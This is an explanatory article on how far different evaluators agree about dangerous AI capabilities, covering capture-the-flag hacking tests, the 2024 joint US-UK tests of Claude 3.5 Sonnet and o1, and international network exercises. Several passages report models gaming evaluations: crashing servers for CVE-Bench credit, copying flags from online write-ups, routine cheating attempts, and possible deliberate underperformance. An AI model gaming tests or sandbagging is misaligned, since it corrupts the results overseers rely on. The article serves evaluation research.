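# Do different evaluators reach the same conclusions about dangerous AI capabilities?

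## What would it mean for two evaluators to agree about a dangerous capability?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as attacking computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Evaluators need these tests because a large language model's abilities emerge in training rather than being designed one by one, and developers mostly find out what a new model can do by trying it. Testing for the harm directly would be dangerous, so evaluators use proxy tasks that approximate it. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual sequence. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for them, and try to get the model to do those tasks. If it can, they take some action, such as holding back the release until the developer has dealt with the risk.

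That action usually depends on a capability threshold, a level of capability that a developer sets in advance and that triggers stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes the process in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). A company's internal team tests the model against the threshold, and if the model crosses it, a further assessment checks whether the safeguards are good enough. If the first test misses a capability, the safeguards assessment doesn't happen, which is one reason to have a second party test the same model and see whether it finds the same thing.

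### One hacking task, from start to score

Hacking tests are the clearest example of the procedure, because a computer can mark them. The common format is "capture the flag", which evaluators borrowed from competitions for human hackers. The task designer hides a secret string, called the flag, in a vulnerable computer system, and the competitor has to break in and retrieve it. Cybench, a public benchmark (a fixed set of tasks that anyone can run), takes its 40 challenges from past such competitions.

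Suppose the target is a small website with a flaw in its login page, and the flag is in a file only the site's administrator can open. The evaluator builds the website inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that should keep the model's actions from affecting other systems. The model receives an opening prompt with the target's address, the goal and the rules. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that each task in tests run by AISI, the UK government's institute, has a defined scope, and that a model that goes outside it has broken the rules even if it finds the flag.

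A language model by itself only produces text, so it needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, manages its memory and turns its output into actions. Some evaluators call this a harness. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, defines an AI agent as at least one model plus such software. The model writes a command, for example one that lists the services running on the target. The scaffold runs it in the sandbox and returns the output as text. The model reads the output and proposes another command, perhaps to fetch the login page, then one that tests how the page handles odd input. This loop may repeat hundreds of times, and when the record grows longer than the model can take in at once, the scaffold determines which parts the model still sees.

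The attempt ends when the model submits the right string or uses up its budget, meaning the tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), steps, attempts, time or money that the evaluator allows. A few lines of code compare the submitted string with the flag and record success or failure. The evaluator usually runs several such attempts, called trials, on each task and then has to summarize the results across tasks in one number. That number may be the average success rate or Pass@k, the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k attempts, which can only stay level or rise as k grows. The evaluator also keeps the full record of commands and outputs, called the log or transcript.

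Marking is harder when a question, such as how to rescue a failed laboratory procedure, has many acceptable answers. For these questions, evaluators write a marking scheme with experts and often let another language model apply it. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes checking these automatic graders against marks from human experts.

Almost every step in this procedure involves choices that affect how well the model does. Elicitation is the use of prompts, scaffolds, tools or further training to bring out what a model can do. It can include getting past the safeguards that make a public model refuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), UK testers work with the open internet available and some safety filters off because they want to know what a model could do for a determined attacker. How close they get to that upper limit is uncertain. In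 2024 AISI wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to be near it.

### Who runs the tests

The developer normally tests a model first, knows it best, and, under the industry's voluntary frameworks, also decides what to do about the result. Government institutes come next. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, dates its first evaluations to November 2023 in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It gives developers feedback, sometimes before release, keeps the UK government informed, and publishes some of its findings. It does not certify models; in 2024 it judged the science too young for an outside test to give confident assurance that a system is safe.

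Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that succeeded the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI evaluates models with US companies and also writes guidance for other testers. In January 2026, CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft of that guidance and described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

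Independent groups tend to specialise. METR, a US nonprofit, is best known for measuring models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, tests what models know and can do in laboratory biology. Both can report their findings to a developer and to the public, but neither can make a developer act on them.

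### Repeating a measurement

Measurement science separates repeatability from reproducibility, two ideas that the word "replicate" runs together. Repeatability is how close results are when the conditions stay fixed. JCGM's *repeatability condition of measurement*, an entry in the international vocabulary of the field, requires the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, with the repeats close together in time. Reproducibility, defined in JCGM's *measurement reproducibility*, is how close results are when conditions such as the location and operators differ, as explained in *Repeatability/Reproducibility*, a teaching page from the French university AgroParisTech. The page also describes an intermediate case, in which one laboratory repeats the measurement over a long period and may change its staff, instruments or calibration.

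In AI evaluation, repeatability is how close the results are when one evaluator reruns the same tasks on the same model with the same scaffold and budget. Reproducibility is how close they are when the same thing is measured by another evaluator or under changed conditions. An institute that retests an old model six months later with a rewritten scaffold would fall between the two.

The analogy is imperfect because a model is less stable than a steel bar. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that outputs vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. It adds that different companies may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one has compressed it to save money. Two evaluators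 can therefore, in effect, test different models without knowing it.

Several published assessments of one model also do not amount to a reproduction. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) reports that Anthropic published evaluations of its Claude Mythos Preview, as did UK AISI and a third group, but that outsiders still could not reproduce the safety-relevant claims.

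### Scores, rankings and verdicts

Evaluators can agree on the score (how many tasks a model solved), the ranking (which of several models is more capable) or the verdict (what they conclude from the results, such as whether a model has crossed a threshold). Agreement on one does not guarantee agreement on another.

Suppose evaluators A and B each test three models on the same 40 hacking tasks. Both have said in advance that a model crosses the threshold if it solves at least 20 of them. B allows a larger budget than A.

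| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 12 of 40 (30%) | 16 of 40 (40%) | both: below |
| Model Y | 18 of 40 (45%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | A: below, B: crossed |
| Model Z | 22 of 40 (55%) | 28 of 40 (70%) | both: crossed |

The evaluators' scores differ by 10 to 15 percentage points for every model, but both evaluators rank the models in the same order. Their verdicts match for X and Z and conflict for Y. Someone could accurately cite the ranking in this table to show that the evaluators agree, or the scores to show that they disagree.

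Nearly identical scores can also produce opposite verdicts. If A finds that a fourth model solves 19 tasks and B finds 20, their scores differ by one task but fall on different sides of the threshold. Conversely, scores of 2 and 18 are far apart, but both count as "below". Evaluators can therefore easily agree on a verdict when a model is far from the threshold, and a high rate of agreement across many models may mean only that most of them were easy cases. This is presumably why outside assessors, according to the Frontier Model Forum, seldom rerun everything and more commonly concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a decision threshold.

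Rankings can be more reliable than scores, because a weak scaffold that lowers every model's score by about the same amount doesn't change the models' order. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI reported the result of their joint test of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download), as a ranking. According to AISI, Kimi K3 trails the leading closed US models on cyber capability. But a scaffold or prompt may suit one model and hamper another, and then the ranking partly reflects how well each model fits the set-up. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says evaluators should always mark answers in the same way, but may need to prompt each model differently if the purpose of the test is to find the most that each can do.

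Evaluators can also disagree about verdicts, because real thresholds are seldom as precise as "20 of 40". Many describe a real-world effect, such as substantial help with making a weapon, and someone has to judge what a test score implies about it. In 2024 AISI said it was working towards tying each threshold to a set of tests and fixing in advance which results would count as crossing it. Until evaluators share such rules, A and B could both find that a model solves 18 of 40 tasks and still reach different verdicts, because one thinks 15 is already alarming or the other doubts that capture-the-flag puzzles are good evidence about real attacks. Outside testers also often publish scores and comparisons without a verdict, which leaves nothing to compare with the developer's conclusion.

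### Agreement is not accuracy

Evaluators who share tasks, a scaffold or a grader can agree because they share the same error, like two people who weigh a parcel on the same miscalibrated scale. There is a documented case of this.

CVE-Bench tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws (CVEs, after the public catalogue that lists them). The grader checks only whether the model has caused a certain effect on a target server, such as making it stop responding. When CAISI searched its old logs in 2025, it found that models had received full marks for crashing servers by flooding them with data, without exploiting the flaw being tested. Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had found ways around the same few tasks. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) estimates that at least 4.8% of CVE-Bench logs contained a success of this kind. *CVE-Bench v2.0* (ddkang) reports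 that agents' success rates fell after a new version of the benchmark closed loopholes. Two evaluators who ran the old tasks could therefore have agreed on a success rate that was too high, and repeating the runs would not have exposed the error.

A shared error can also make a model look harmless. On an early test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, one type of flaw. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt, according to Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. Two teams that both used the original set-up would probably have confirmed each other's 5%. The model is long out of date, but the same problem can arise with newer ones.

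The value of agreement depends on how much the evaluators had in common. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes confirmation, in which an outsider reruns or reviews the developer's tests, from robustness work, in which the outsider uses different methods. Rerunning the tests can catch mistakes in how the developer ran them, but any flaw in the tasks will affect both sets of results. A matching conclusion reached with different methods is much stronger evidence, but a mismatch is hard to interpret because the two parties may have measured different things.

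Sensible checks can also make evaluators less independent. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to check that early results are broadly in line with the developer's published scores and to investigate large gaps, because a gap may mean that they have a degraded copy of the model. This is good advice for catching faults, but it means that results which disagree with the developer's get more scrutiny than results which match, so some of the eventual agreement comes from the checking.

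### Why the higher of two results often tells more

When two honest evaluators disagree about a dangerous capability, splitting the difference is usually a mistake, because there are many more ways for a model to fail at a task it can do than to complete one it can't. It can fail because of a confusing prompt, a tool that crashes, a small budget, a refusal, or a scaffold that drops a crucial piece of output. Some researchers also worry that a model might deliberately underperform if it recognised that it was being tested. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can set a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound. A genuine success shows that the model has the capability, while a failure may reflect only what one evaluator managed to elicit. If one evaluator finds more capability than another, the most likely explanation is that it was better at eliciting it.

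Several errors can inflate scores, so a high score may not show genuine capability. Test questions or answers may have leaked into the model's training data. The model may also be able to find the answer during the test. CAISI found a Cybench flag in a configuration file that its agents could open, and saw OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 fetch flags from write-ups posted online after the original competitions. Evaluators can also mislead themselves by tuning prompts on the tasks whose scores they report. The usual remedy is to tune on one set of tasks and score on another, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests holding back 20 to 30% of the items for the final score.

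How much cheating inflates results depends on what evaluators catch. In UK AISI's analysis of July 2026, every model it checked attempted to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Attempts are far more common than successes. Hamin and Edelman found successful cheating in at least 0.3% of Cybench logs, too few to change a score much. AISI reviews transcripts by hand and believes that no successful cheating has affected its published capability results. But it also reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers who are rushing to finish before a release have less time to look for cheating.

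So the higher result deserves more weight once someone has read the logs behind it. In the invented example, B reported 24 solved tasks for model Y and A reported 18. If B's logs show real break-ins, Y has crossed the threshold, and A's lower figure is not evidence against this. If the logs show that Y copied five of the flags from the internet, its count drops to 19, just below the threshold.

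## What did the joint US and UK tests of 2024 find when two institutes tested one model?

In April 2024, the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) announced that it had signed an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), CAISI's predecessor, to test advanced models together. The institutes published two joint reports that year, one in November on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one in December on OpenAI's o1. Both institutes had access to each model for a limited period before release and shared their initial findings with the developer before launch.

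Both models are long out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest. The reports are still useful because they contain detailed results from two evaluators who tested the same model at the same time. The institutes also measured several of the same models in both rounds, so readers can compare how much the two institutes' results differed with how much each institute's own results changed between rounds.

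The tests were joint only in a limited sense: US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes "separate but complementary tests". Each institute chose, ran and scored its own tasks, and the two cooperated on methods and interpretation. Neither reran the other's tasks, so the reports can show whether two teams with different tests would come to the same view of a model, but not whether a second team would get the same score on the same test.

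### One scaffold design, two sets of tasks

The institutes did use the same scaffold design, a simple "ReAct-style" loop in which the model alternates between proposing a command and reading its output. They chose tools from a common set: a command line, a Python interpreter, a file editor, a program for taking apart compiled software (for hacking tasks only) and a way to submit an answer. Both gave each model ten attempts at each cyber task and reported Pass@10. Before the full test, staff at both institutes ran the model on practice tasks, read the logs, and fixed prompts and environments that were holding it back.

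The tasks were different.

| | US AISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Cybench: 40 public tasks | 47 tasks: 32 private, 15 public |
| Measure of difficulty | Time the fastest human team needed | Experts' rating of the skill required |
| Message limit (cyber) | 100 per attempt | Not stated |
| Software and AI development | MLAgentBench: improve a machine-learning program | 14 task families, just over half adapted from METR |
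| Biology | LAB-Bench: multiple-choice questions | Results not published |

UK AISI rates tasks from 0 to 6. Someone with little or no security knowledge, such as a software engineer, should be able to do a "technical non-expert" task (level 1). An "apprentice" task (level 2) requires one to three years of professional security experience, and a "practitioner" task (level 3) requires three to ten. The private tasks let UK AISI model particular kinds of misuse and made it less likely that a model had seen the answers in training. The new Sonnet performed slightly worse on the private tasks than on the public ones. Contamination could explain that, but so could the small number of tasks or a difference in difficulty.

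Both institutes compared the model under test with publicly available "reference models" to judge how much its release would add. In the November round, US AISI and UK AISI optimized their scaffolds particularly for the new and older versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They said this gave a conservative estimate of whether the new Sonnet was significantly more capable than the alternatives, because any bias would favour the model whose risks they were assessing. But it also meant that small gaps between Sonnet and OpenAI's models might be due to the scaffolds.

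### Hacking: the November results

These are the Pass@10 results for the new Sonnet:

| Test | New Sonnet | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|
| US: Cybench (40 tasks) | 32.5% | 35% |
| UK: technical non-expert level (29 tasks) | 90% | 82% |
| UK: apprentice level (14 tasks) | 36% | 29% |

The new Sonnet appears to trail the "best reference model" in the US test and lead it in the UK one, but the two tests used different sets of reference models. US AISI compared the new Sonnet with the older Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early release of OpenAI's o1 line. UK AISI's published comparison included only the older Sonnet and GPT-4o, so it doesn't show how the new Sonnet compared with o1-preview.

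Both institutes compared the new Sonnet with the older one. In the US per-task results, the new Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 tasks at least once and the older one solved 14, but the new Sonnet had a higher average success rate over all attempts, at 26.5% against 25.3%. US AISI concluded that any difference between the new Sonnet and the best reference models was smaller than measurement error, so I wouldn't say the US results really conflict with the UK's finding that the new model was somewhat better.

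UK AISI also had a human operator give the new Sonnet hints, or step in when it got stuck, on tasks it had previously failed. The US institute did not report doing this. The method checks whether the model failed for a shallow reason, such as misreading the prompt, or because it lacked a skill. On one hard task with three vulnerabilities, the model consistently found two, but even with extra hints it showed no sign of being able to exploit the cryptographic flaw at the core of the task. On another, which involved redirecting victims by corrupting a network's address records, it made a correct plan once it understood the task but couldn't carry it out. Failures with human help are better evidence of a limit than ten failed automatic runs, though UK AISI tested only three tasks this way.

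### Hacking: opposite rankings for o1

In December the institutes ranked o1 on opposite sides of the best reference model. These are again Pass@10 scores:

| Test | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|
| US: Cybench (40 tasks) | 45% | 35% |
| UK: technical non-expert level | 79% | 90% |
| UK: apprentice level | 36% (46% in the report's summary) | 46% |

The apprentice-level cyber score for o1 is uncertain. The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gives it as 46% in the summary that opens the cyber section, which would tie o1 with the best reference model, but as 36% in the detailed results. The shorter web version, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, also gives 36%, so that is probably the intended figure. However, the detailed results refer to 13 apprentice tasks, and no whole number of tasks out of 13 comes to 36% (four is 31% and five is 38%), so either the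 score or the task count must be slightly off. With any of these scores, o1 did not beat the best reference model at this level.

o1 looked like the strongest hacker of the five models in the US tests, while the new Sonnet looked strongest in the UK tests. But the institutes jointly concluded that o1 performed largely on par with the reference models, apart from some additional capability in cryptography challenges. UK AISI described o1's results as within the margin of error of the best reference models.

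The per-task results show that each ranking depended on a small number of tasks. In the US test, every model solved the same 11 easy tasks at least once, and no model solved any of the 16 hardest, which had each taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. The ranking therefore depended on the 13 tasks in between. Of those, o1 solved every task that any reference model solved, plus three more, all in cryptography. It solved one of the three on all ten attempts, another on three attempts and the last on only one. Without these three tasks, its score would have been 37.5%, one task ahead of the best reference model.

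Task choice is a plausible reason for the reversal. Cryptography makes up 15 of Cybench's 40 tasks, while UK AISI sorts its tasks into nine domains, such as finding vulnerabilities and operating on networks, none of which is cryptography. The US test may therefore have drawn more heavily on the skill in which o1 had improved. On the UK's vulnerability tasks, o1 solved none that every reference model had missed, and the new Sonnet solved one practitioner-level task that o1 did not. The UK gap is also small. If the suite still had 29 non-expert tasks, as it did in November, 79% and 90% correspond to 23 and 26 tasks. Gaps of three or four tasks may be due to chance, which a later section tests.

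### Faults in the version of o1 that the institutes tested

The early version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. In a ReAct-style loop, the model loses a step whenever the scaffold can't parse its text as a command, even if the idea behind it was good.

US AISI and UK AISI responded by rewriting prompts and adding simple mechanisms that helped the agent recover from errors. Some problems remained after the first full run, so staff went back to the practice tasks, reduced the bugs further and reran all the tests. The institutes cautioned that a version of o1 better optimized for tool use might score higher on many of the tests, and they made no claims about other versions of the model. UK AISI added that it couldn't assess the upper limit of o1's cyber capabilities in the time available.

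The institutes don't report whether they applied the same repairs. US AISI mentions adaptations specific to o1 in its account of the Cybench runs. UK AISI says it adjusted its cyber agent on a separate set of practice challenges but doesn't list what it changed for o1. The published material therefore doesn't rule out that one institute repaired o1 more successfully than the other, which alone could have reversed the ranking.

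Testing of the new Sonnet also involved repairs like those made for o1. In November UK AISI fixed a Python tool that was timing out and put the target machine's name directly into the prompt, and it reported that these two changes raised performance. It also manually gave the model credit when it had found the flag but submitted it in the wrong format because the instructions were ambiguous.

The 100-message limit may have affected o1 more than the other models. US AISI plotted the average Cybench success rate against the number of messages allowed, counting only the successes in finished runs that came within each limit. In November, a limit of 15 messages would have significantly reduced every model's success rate, but lowering the limit from 100 to 50 would have reduced the new Sonnet's by less than 1%. US AISI took this as a sign that allowing more than 100 messages would have had only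 a modest effect.

That inference looks weaker for o1. In the December plot, o1 was no more efficient than the best reference model at low message counts, but it kept solving tasks after the other models had largely levelled off. An evaluator who stopped at a few dozen messages might have found no lead for o1, and one who allowed 200 might have found a bigger one. The method only shortens completed runs, so it can't show what a higher limit would have changed. UK AISI used a constant message limit but didn't state its size, so nobody can check whether a tighter limit contributed to o1's lower ranking there.

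### Software and AI development

The two institutes' software tests had less in common than their hacking tests. US AISI used MLAgentBench, in which the agent receives a machine-learning problem, usually with a working program, and tries to improve the program's quality or speed. A score of 0% means no improvement on the baseline, and 100% means matching the best human submission. UK AISI used 14 task families, ranging from fixing a broken Linux server to answering questions that require web browsing, and reported the average share of attempts that succeeded (Pass@1).

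| Test | New Sonnet (November) | Best reference | o1 (December) | Best reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: MLAgentBench | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: machine learning | 5% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

In November the two institutes agreed that the new Sonnet was ahead. (The summary gives the best reference model, the older Sonnet, 48% on MLAgentBench, but the detailed results give it 46%.) In December both found o1 roughly level with the best reference model, except in software engineering, where UK AISI scored it 17 points below the new Sonnet.

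The two institutes' results do not really conflict, but their tests hardly overlap. Both tested o1 on machine learning, where it scored 48% in the US test and 2% in the UK one. The US test, MLAgentBench, gave agents partial credit for making a program somewhat better, while UK AISI counted anything below 80% as failure. UK AISI's score also rested on just two task families. One asks the agent to find the bugs in a faulty training run, and the other asks it to write an efficient program that removes duplicates from a dataset, which takes an expert about six hours. A policymaker who wanted to know how good o1 was at AI development would have got very different impressions from the two scores.

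Some of o1's deficit in software engineering disappears with more attempts. It built a simple web service on 80% of attempts, against 100% for the new Sonnet, and completed a task that involved imitating Anthropic's programming interface on 30%, against 60%. But both models completed each task at least once in ten attempts. The published Pass@10 scores for the six software families average about 91% for o1 and 93% for the new Sonnet. The US results also depend on the measure. On average score, o1 was a point behind the best reference model, but on the best of ten attempts at each task it came first with 81%, ahead of o1-preview's 78% and the new Sonnet's 73%. The best of ten would matter more to an attacker who can try repeatedly and recognise success.

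In UK AISI's suite, o1 fell furthest behind the reference models on "Bugged Tools", a task in which some of the tools the agent must use may be faulty. It succeeded on 24% of attempts, compared with 73% for o1-preview and 72% for the new Sonnet. This is roughly what we'd expect from a model with tool-calling problems, although UK AISI didn't make the connection. o1 did better than every reference model on three levels of web-browsing questions.

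### Biology: one set of published results

UK AISI tested both models in biology but chose not to publish its findings, so we can't tell whether the institutes agreed. US AISI published results on five of the eight categories of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions on practical research tasks. They covered DNA and protein sequences (600 questions), tables from papers (244), figures from papers (181), laboratory protocols (108) and molecular cloning (33), which means assembling pieces of DNA. LAB-Bench's designers had collected answers from PhD-level experts, so the models could be compared with humans.

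The experts had been able to use outside tools for the sequence and cloning questions. US AISI therefore gave the models a Python interpreter with standard biology packages for those categories, then repeated the test without it. Its findings were:

| Category | New Sonnet (November) | o1 (December) |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences, without tools | Significantly below experts | Below experts |
| Sequences, with tools | Slightly better than experts | Approaching experts |
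| Cloning, without tools | Significantly below experts | Below experts |
| Cloning, with tools | Significantly below experts, no clear gain from tools | Below experts, marginal gain from tools |
| Protocols and figures | Significantly below experts | Below experts |
| Tables | Similar to experts | Similar to experts |

An evaluator who tested the new Sonnet without tools would have reported that it was well below experts at sequence questions, while one who tested it with tools would have reported the opposite. US AISI argued that the results with tools better represent real-world benefits and risks, because real users often have similar tools.

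Two further checks in December changed o1's results. When US AISI asked the cloning questions 20 times and took o1's most frequent answer, o1 with tools matched the experts. When it turned 200 of the sequence questions from multiple choice into open questions, o1 and most of the reference models generally did worse, probably because they could no longer eliminate wrong options. The grader marked some answers wrong for tiny errors, such as when o1 gave the length of a DNA fragment as 380 and the answer key had 379. US AISI remained uncertain how these results translated into real-world risk and suggested laboratory studies with human participants as a better guide.

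### The same models, measured twice

The November models served as reference models in December, so US AISI tested four models on Cybench and three on MLAgentBench in both rounds. This is the previous section's intermediate case between repeatability and reproducibility, because the same institute ran the tests but some conditions had changed.

| Model | Cybench Pass@10, Nov → Dec | Cybench average, Nov → Dec | MLAgentBench average, Nov → Dec |
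|---|---|---|---|
| New Sonnet | 32.5% → 35.0% | 26.5% → 29.8% | 57% → 49% |
| Older Sonnet | 35.0% → 32.5% | 25.3% → 26.2% | 46% → 30% |
| o1-preview | 35.0% → 35.0% | 25.8% → 25.8% | not tested → 49% |
| GPT-4o | 30.0% → 27.5% | 19.0% → 21.0% | 34% → 24% |

(The November Pass@10 figures for the three reference models come from counting the tasks they solved in the per-task results. For GPT-4o on MLAgentBench, the November report has an overall average of 22.5%, but its nine task scores average 34%, which is the figure used here.)

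Cybench results were similar in both rounds, which used the same 40 tasks, ten attempts and 100-message limit. No model's Pass@10 changed by more than one task, but a one-task change was enough to reverse the order of the two Sonnets. The older one was ahead in November and the new one in December.

Success rates on individual tasks changed much more between the two rounds than the totals did. On a web-hacking task called "back-to-the-past", the new Sonnet's success rate rose from 70% to 100%, o1-preview's from 60% to 100%, the older Sonnet's from 40% to 100% and GPT-4o's from 20% to 40%. Four models would rarely all improve on the same task by chance, so US AISI had probably changed something in the scaffold or the task's environment, though it doesn't mention a change to this task.

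MLAgentBench did not hold up. The older Sonnet lost 16 points between November and December, which is more than the 10 or 11 points that separated o1 from the best reference model in each institute's cyber tests. US AISI made at least four changes in between:

- It doubled the number of attempts per task from five to ten.
- It raised the message limit from 60 to 100.
- It capped total tool time at 120 minutes per attempt. In November only single tool calls had a limit (10 minutes), so an attempt could in principle run for 10 hours.
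- It dropped a house-price prediction task from the results. The December text still refers to nine tasks, but the results cover eight.

It also changed the rules on when and how agents could submit work. Extra attempts should make an average steadier without raising or lowering it, and extra messages should help if they have any effect. The missing task explains little of the drop in scores. If we recompute the November averages on the eight remaining tasks, the new Sonnet still falls from 58% to 49%, the older Sonnet from 44% to 30% and GPT-4o from 31% to 24%.

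This leaves the time cap as the most likely cause. In November the older Sonnet's attempts used an average of 89 minutes of tool time, the new Sonnet's 73 and GPT-4o's 59, so a fair number of the older Sonnet's attempts presumably ran past two hours. The models' scores also fell in the same order, by about 14, 9 and 7 points. But three models are too few to establish a pattern, and chance played some part too. Over a third of the older Sonnet's drop came from a single task, speeding up a language model, where its score fell from 47% to 3%. Its scores on that task had varied widely across five attempts in November, so one or two lucky runs may have inflated the earlier figure.

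Other possible causes can't be checked from the reports. The scaffolds had been tuned for the two Sonnets in November and were then changed to accommodate o1. The new Sonnet may also have differed slightly, since US AISI tested a pre-release version in November and the public version, through Amazon's Bedrock service, in December. That can't explain the older Sonnet's larger drop, because both reports list the same version of that model from Anthropic's own service.

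UK AISI's repeated measurements were mostly stable for the new Sonnet. On 13 of the 14 task families in its November suite, the model's success rate in December was within ten percentage points of the earlier rate. Its cyber score stayed at 90% at the non-expert level and rose from 36% (five of 14 tasks) to 46% (six of 13) at the apprentice level. The older Sonnet's results varied more, and its success rate on a task about calculating profits went from 30% to 63%.

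The new Sonnet's overall software engineering scores of 66% in November and 67% in December are close only by coincidence. UK AISI had moved Bugged Tools, where the model scored 72%, out of the software group and added a harder task, where it scored 21%. A jump from 20% to 60% on the task of imitating Anthropic's interface offset most of the resulting drop. UK AISI also acknowledged problems with its November data, including tasks it hadn't run the intended number of times and technical failures it may have counted as the model's.

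### Joint tests since 2024

UK AISI's list of posts, which runs to 26 October 2026, has only one joint evaluation with its US counterpart after the o1 report. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cyber capabilities, and it tests a Chinese model that its developer, Moonshot AI, had already released. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 achieved no full exploits on a set of 41 tasks, while the leading US models achieved them on 20.

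## What happens when several government institutes run the same test?

US AISI and UK AISI gave the same models different tests in 2024. Finding out how much a result depends on who runs the test requires several institutes to give one model the same tasks. Laboratories in other sciences regularly run interlaboratory comparisons of this kind. Each laboratory measures an identical sample, and the spread of their results shows how reproducible the method is.

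The nearest equivalent in AI evaluation is a set of three joint exercises by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which has since become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members mostly divided the work between them instead of duplicating it:

| Date | Test | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | School maths (GSM8K) and reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | US, UK and Singapore |
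| November 2024 | Knowledge questions in 14 languages (MMMLU) | US |
| February 2025 | Safeguards in ten languages | Singapore; Japan and Australia each reran one language |
| February 2025 | Hacking (Cybench and a French benchmark) | UK |
| July 2025 | Agents tempted into fraud or leaks of private information | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations |
| July 2025 | Hacking (Cybench and InterCode) | UK, EU and Australia |

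Readers can compare scores between institutes only for GSM8K and SQuAD 2.0, and neither tests a dangerous capability. The members mainly wanted better methods. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes the July exercise as an effort to improve testing, not to rank models.

### School maths and reading comprehension

In the November 2024 exercise, the three institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. All three put eight solved examples in the prompt and had the model write out its reasoning before answering, and the US and Singapore used the same eight examples. Even so, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that the scores differed by more than five percentage points.

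The cause was in the marking. GSM8K counts an answer as right only if it matches the correct number exactly, but the model's output is several lines of working with the answer somewhere near the end. A piece of code called a parser has to extract that number, and if it extracts the wrong one, a correct answer is marked wrong. A tight token limit also lowers scores, because a model that runs out of tokens halfway through its working never gets to the answer.

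The three teams shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to these two causes. After the repairs, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, compared with 96.4% (± 0.5) for the US and 94.8% (± 0.6) for the UK. So 6.3 points of Singapore's original shortfall did not reflect the model's ability. The remaining 1.6-point gap between the US and the UK is larger than their two stated margins combined. The US and Singapore, which shared their solved examples, finished only 0.2 points apart, so the UK's choice of examples might explain some of the UK's difference.

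The institutes' scores on SQuAD 2.0 differed for another reason. This benchmark asks questions about a passage, including some the passage doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes something up. Its F1 score combines precision (how much of the model's answer was right) with recall (how much of the right answer the model gave).

| Institute | Set-up | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| UK | No examples, basic instructions, no written reasoning | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
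| Singapore | Four examples, basic instructions, no written reasoning | 77.5 |
| US | No examples, detailed instructions, written reasoning | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The scores differed because the US had spent more time on its prompt, not because anyone had made a mistake. The US changed both the instructions and the reasoning, so it's unclear from the figures which change helped more. To help reconcile the scores, the institutes discussed the trade-offs between prompting methods and reported the range of results across prompting strategies, which also gave a fuller description of the model. If SQuAD 2.0 had been a test of a dangerous capability, an evaluator with only the UK's score would have underestimated the model by more than nine points.

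The network named several other choices that can move a score, but published no figures for them:

- **Benchmark version.** Copies of a benchmark may differ in which faulty questions someone has fixed or removed.
- **Model version and quantization.** Quantization means storing the numbers that make up a model less precisely to save memory. At 16 bits per number, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, and at 8 bits about half of that. The compressed copy may answer some questions differently.
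- **Hosting and temperature.** The same files can behave differently on different hardware or software, and a higher temperature makes the output more random.

The exercise shows that parsing, token limits and prompts can each change results by several points, but not how their effects compare with that of quantization. The network suggested that institutes register their methods before testing and agree on how to report negative results.

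### Ten languages

Only the US ran MMMLU, where Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The US gave the model worked examples in English whichever language it was testing, which may have contributed to the gap. This led the members to involve native speakers in the next exercise.

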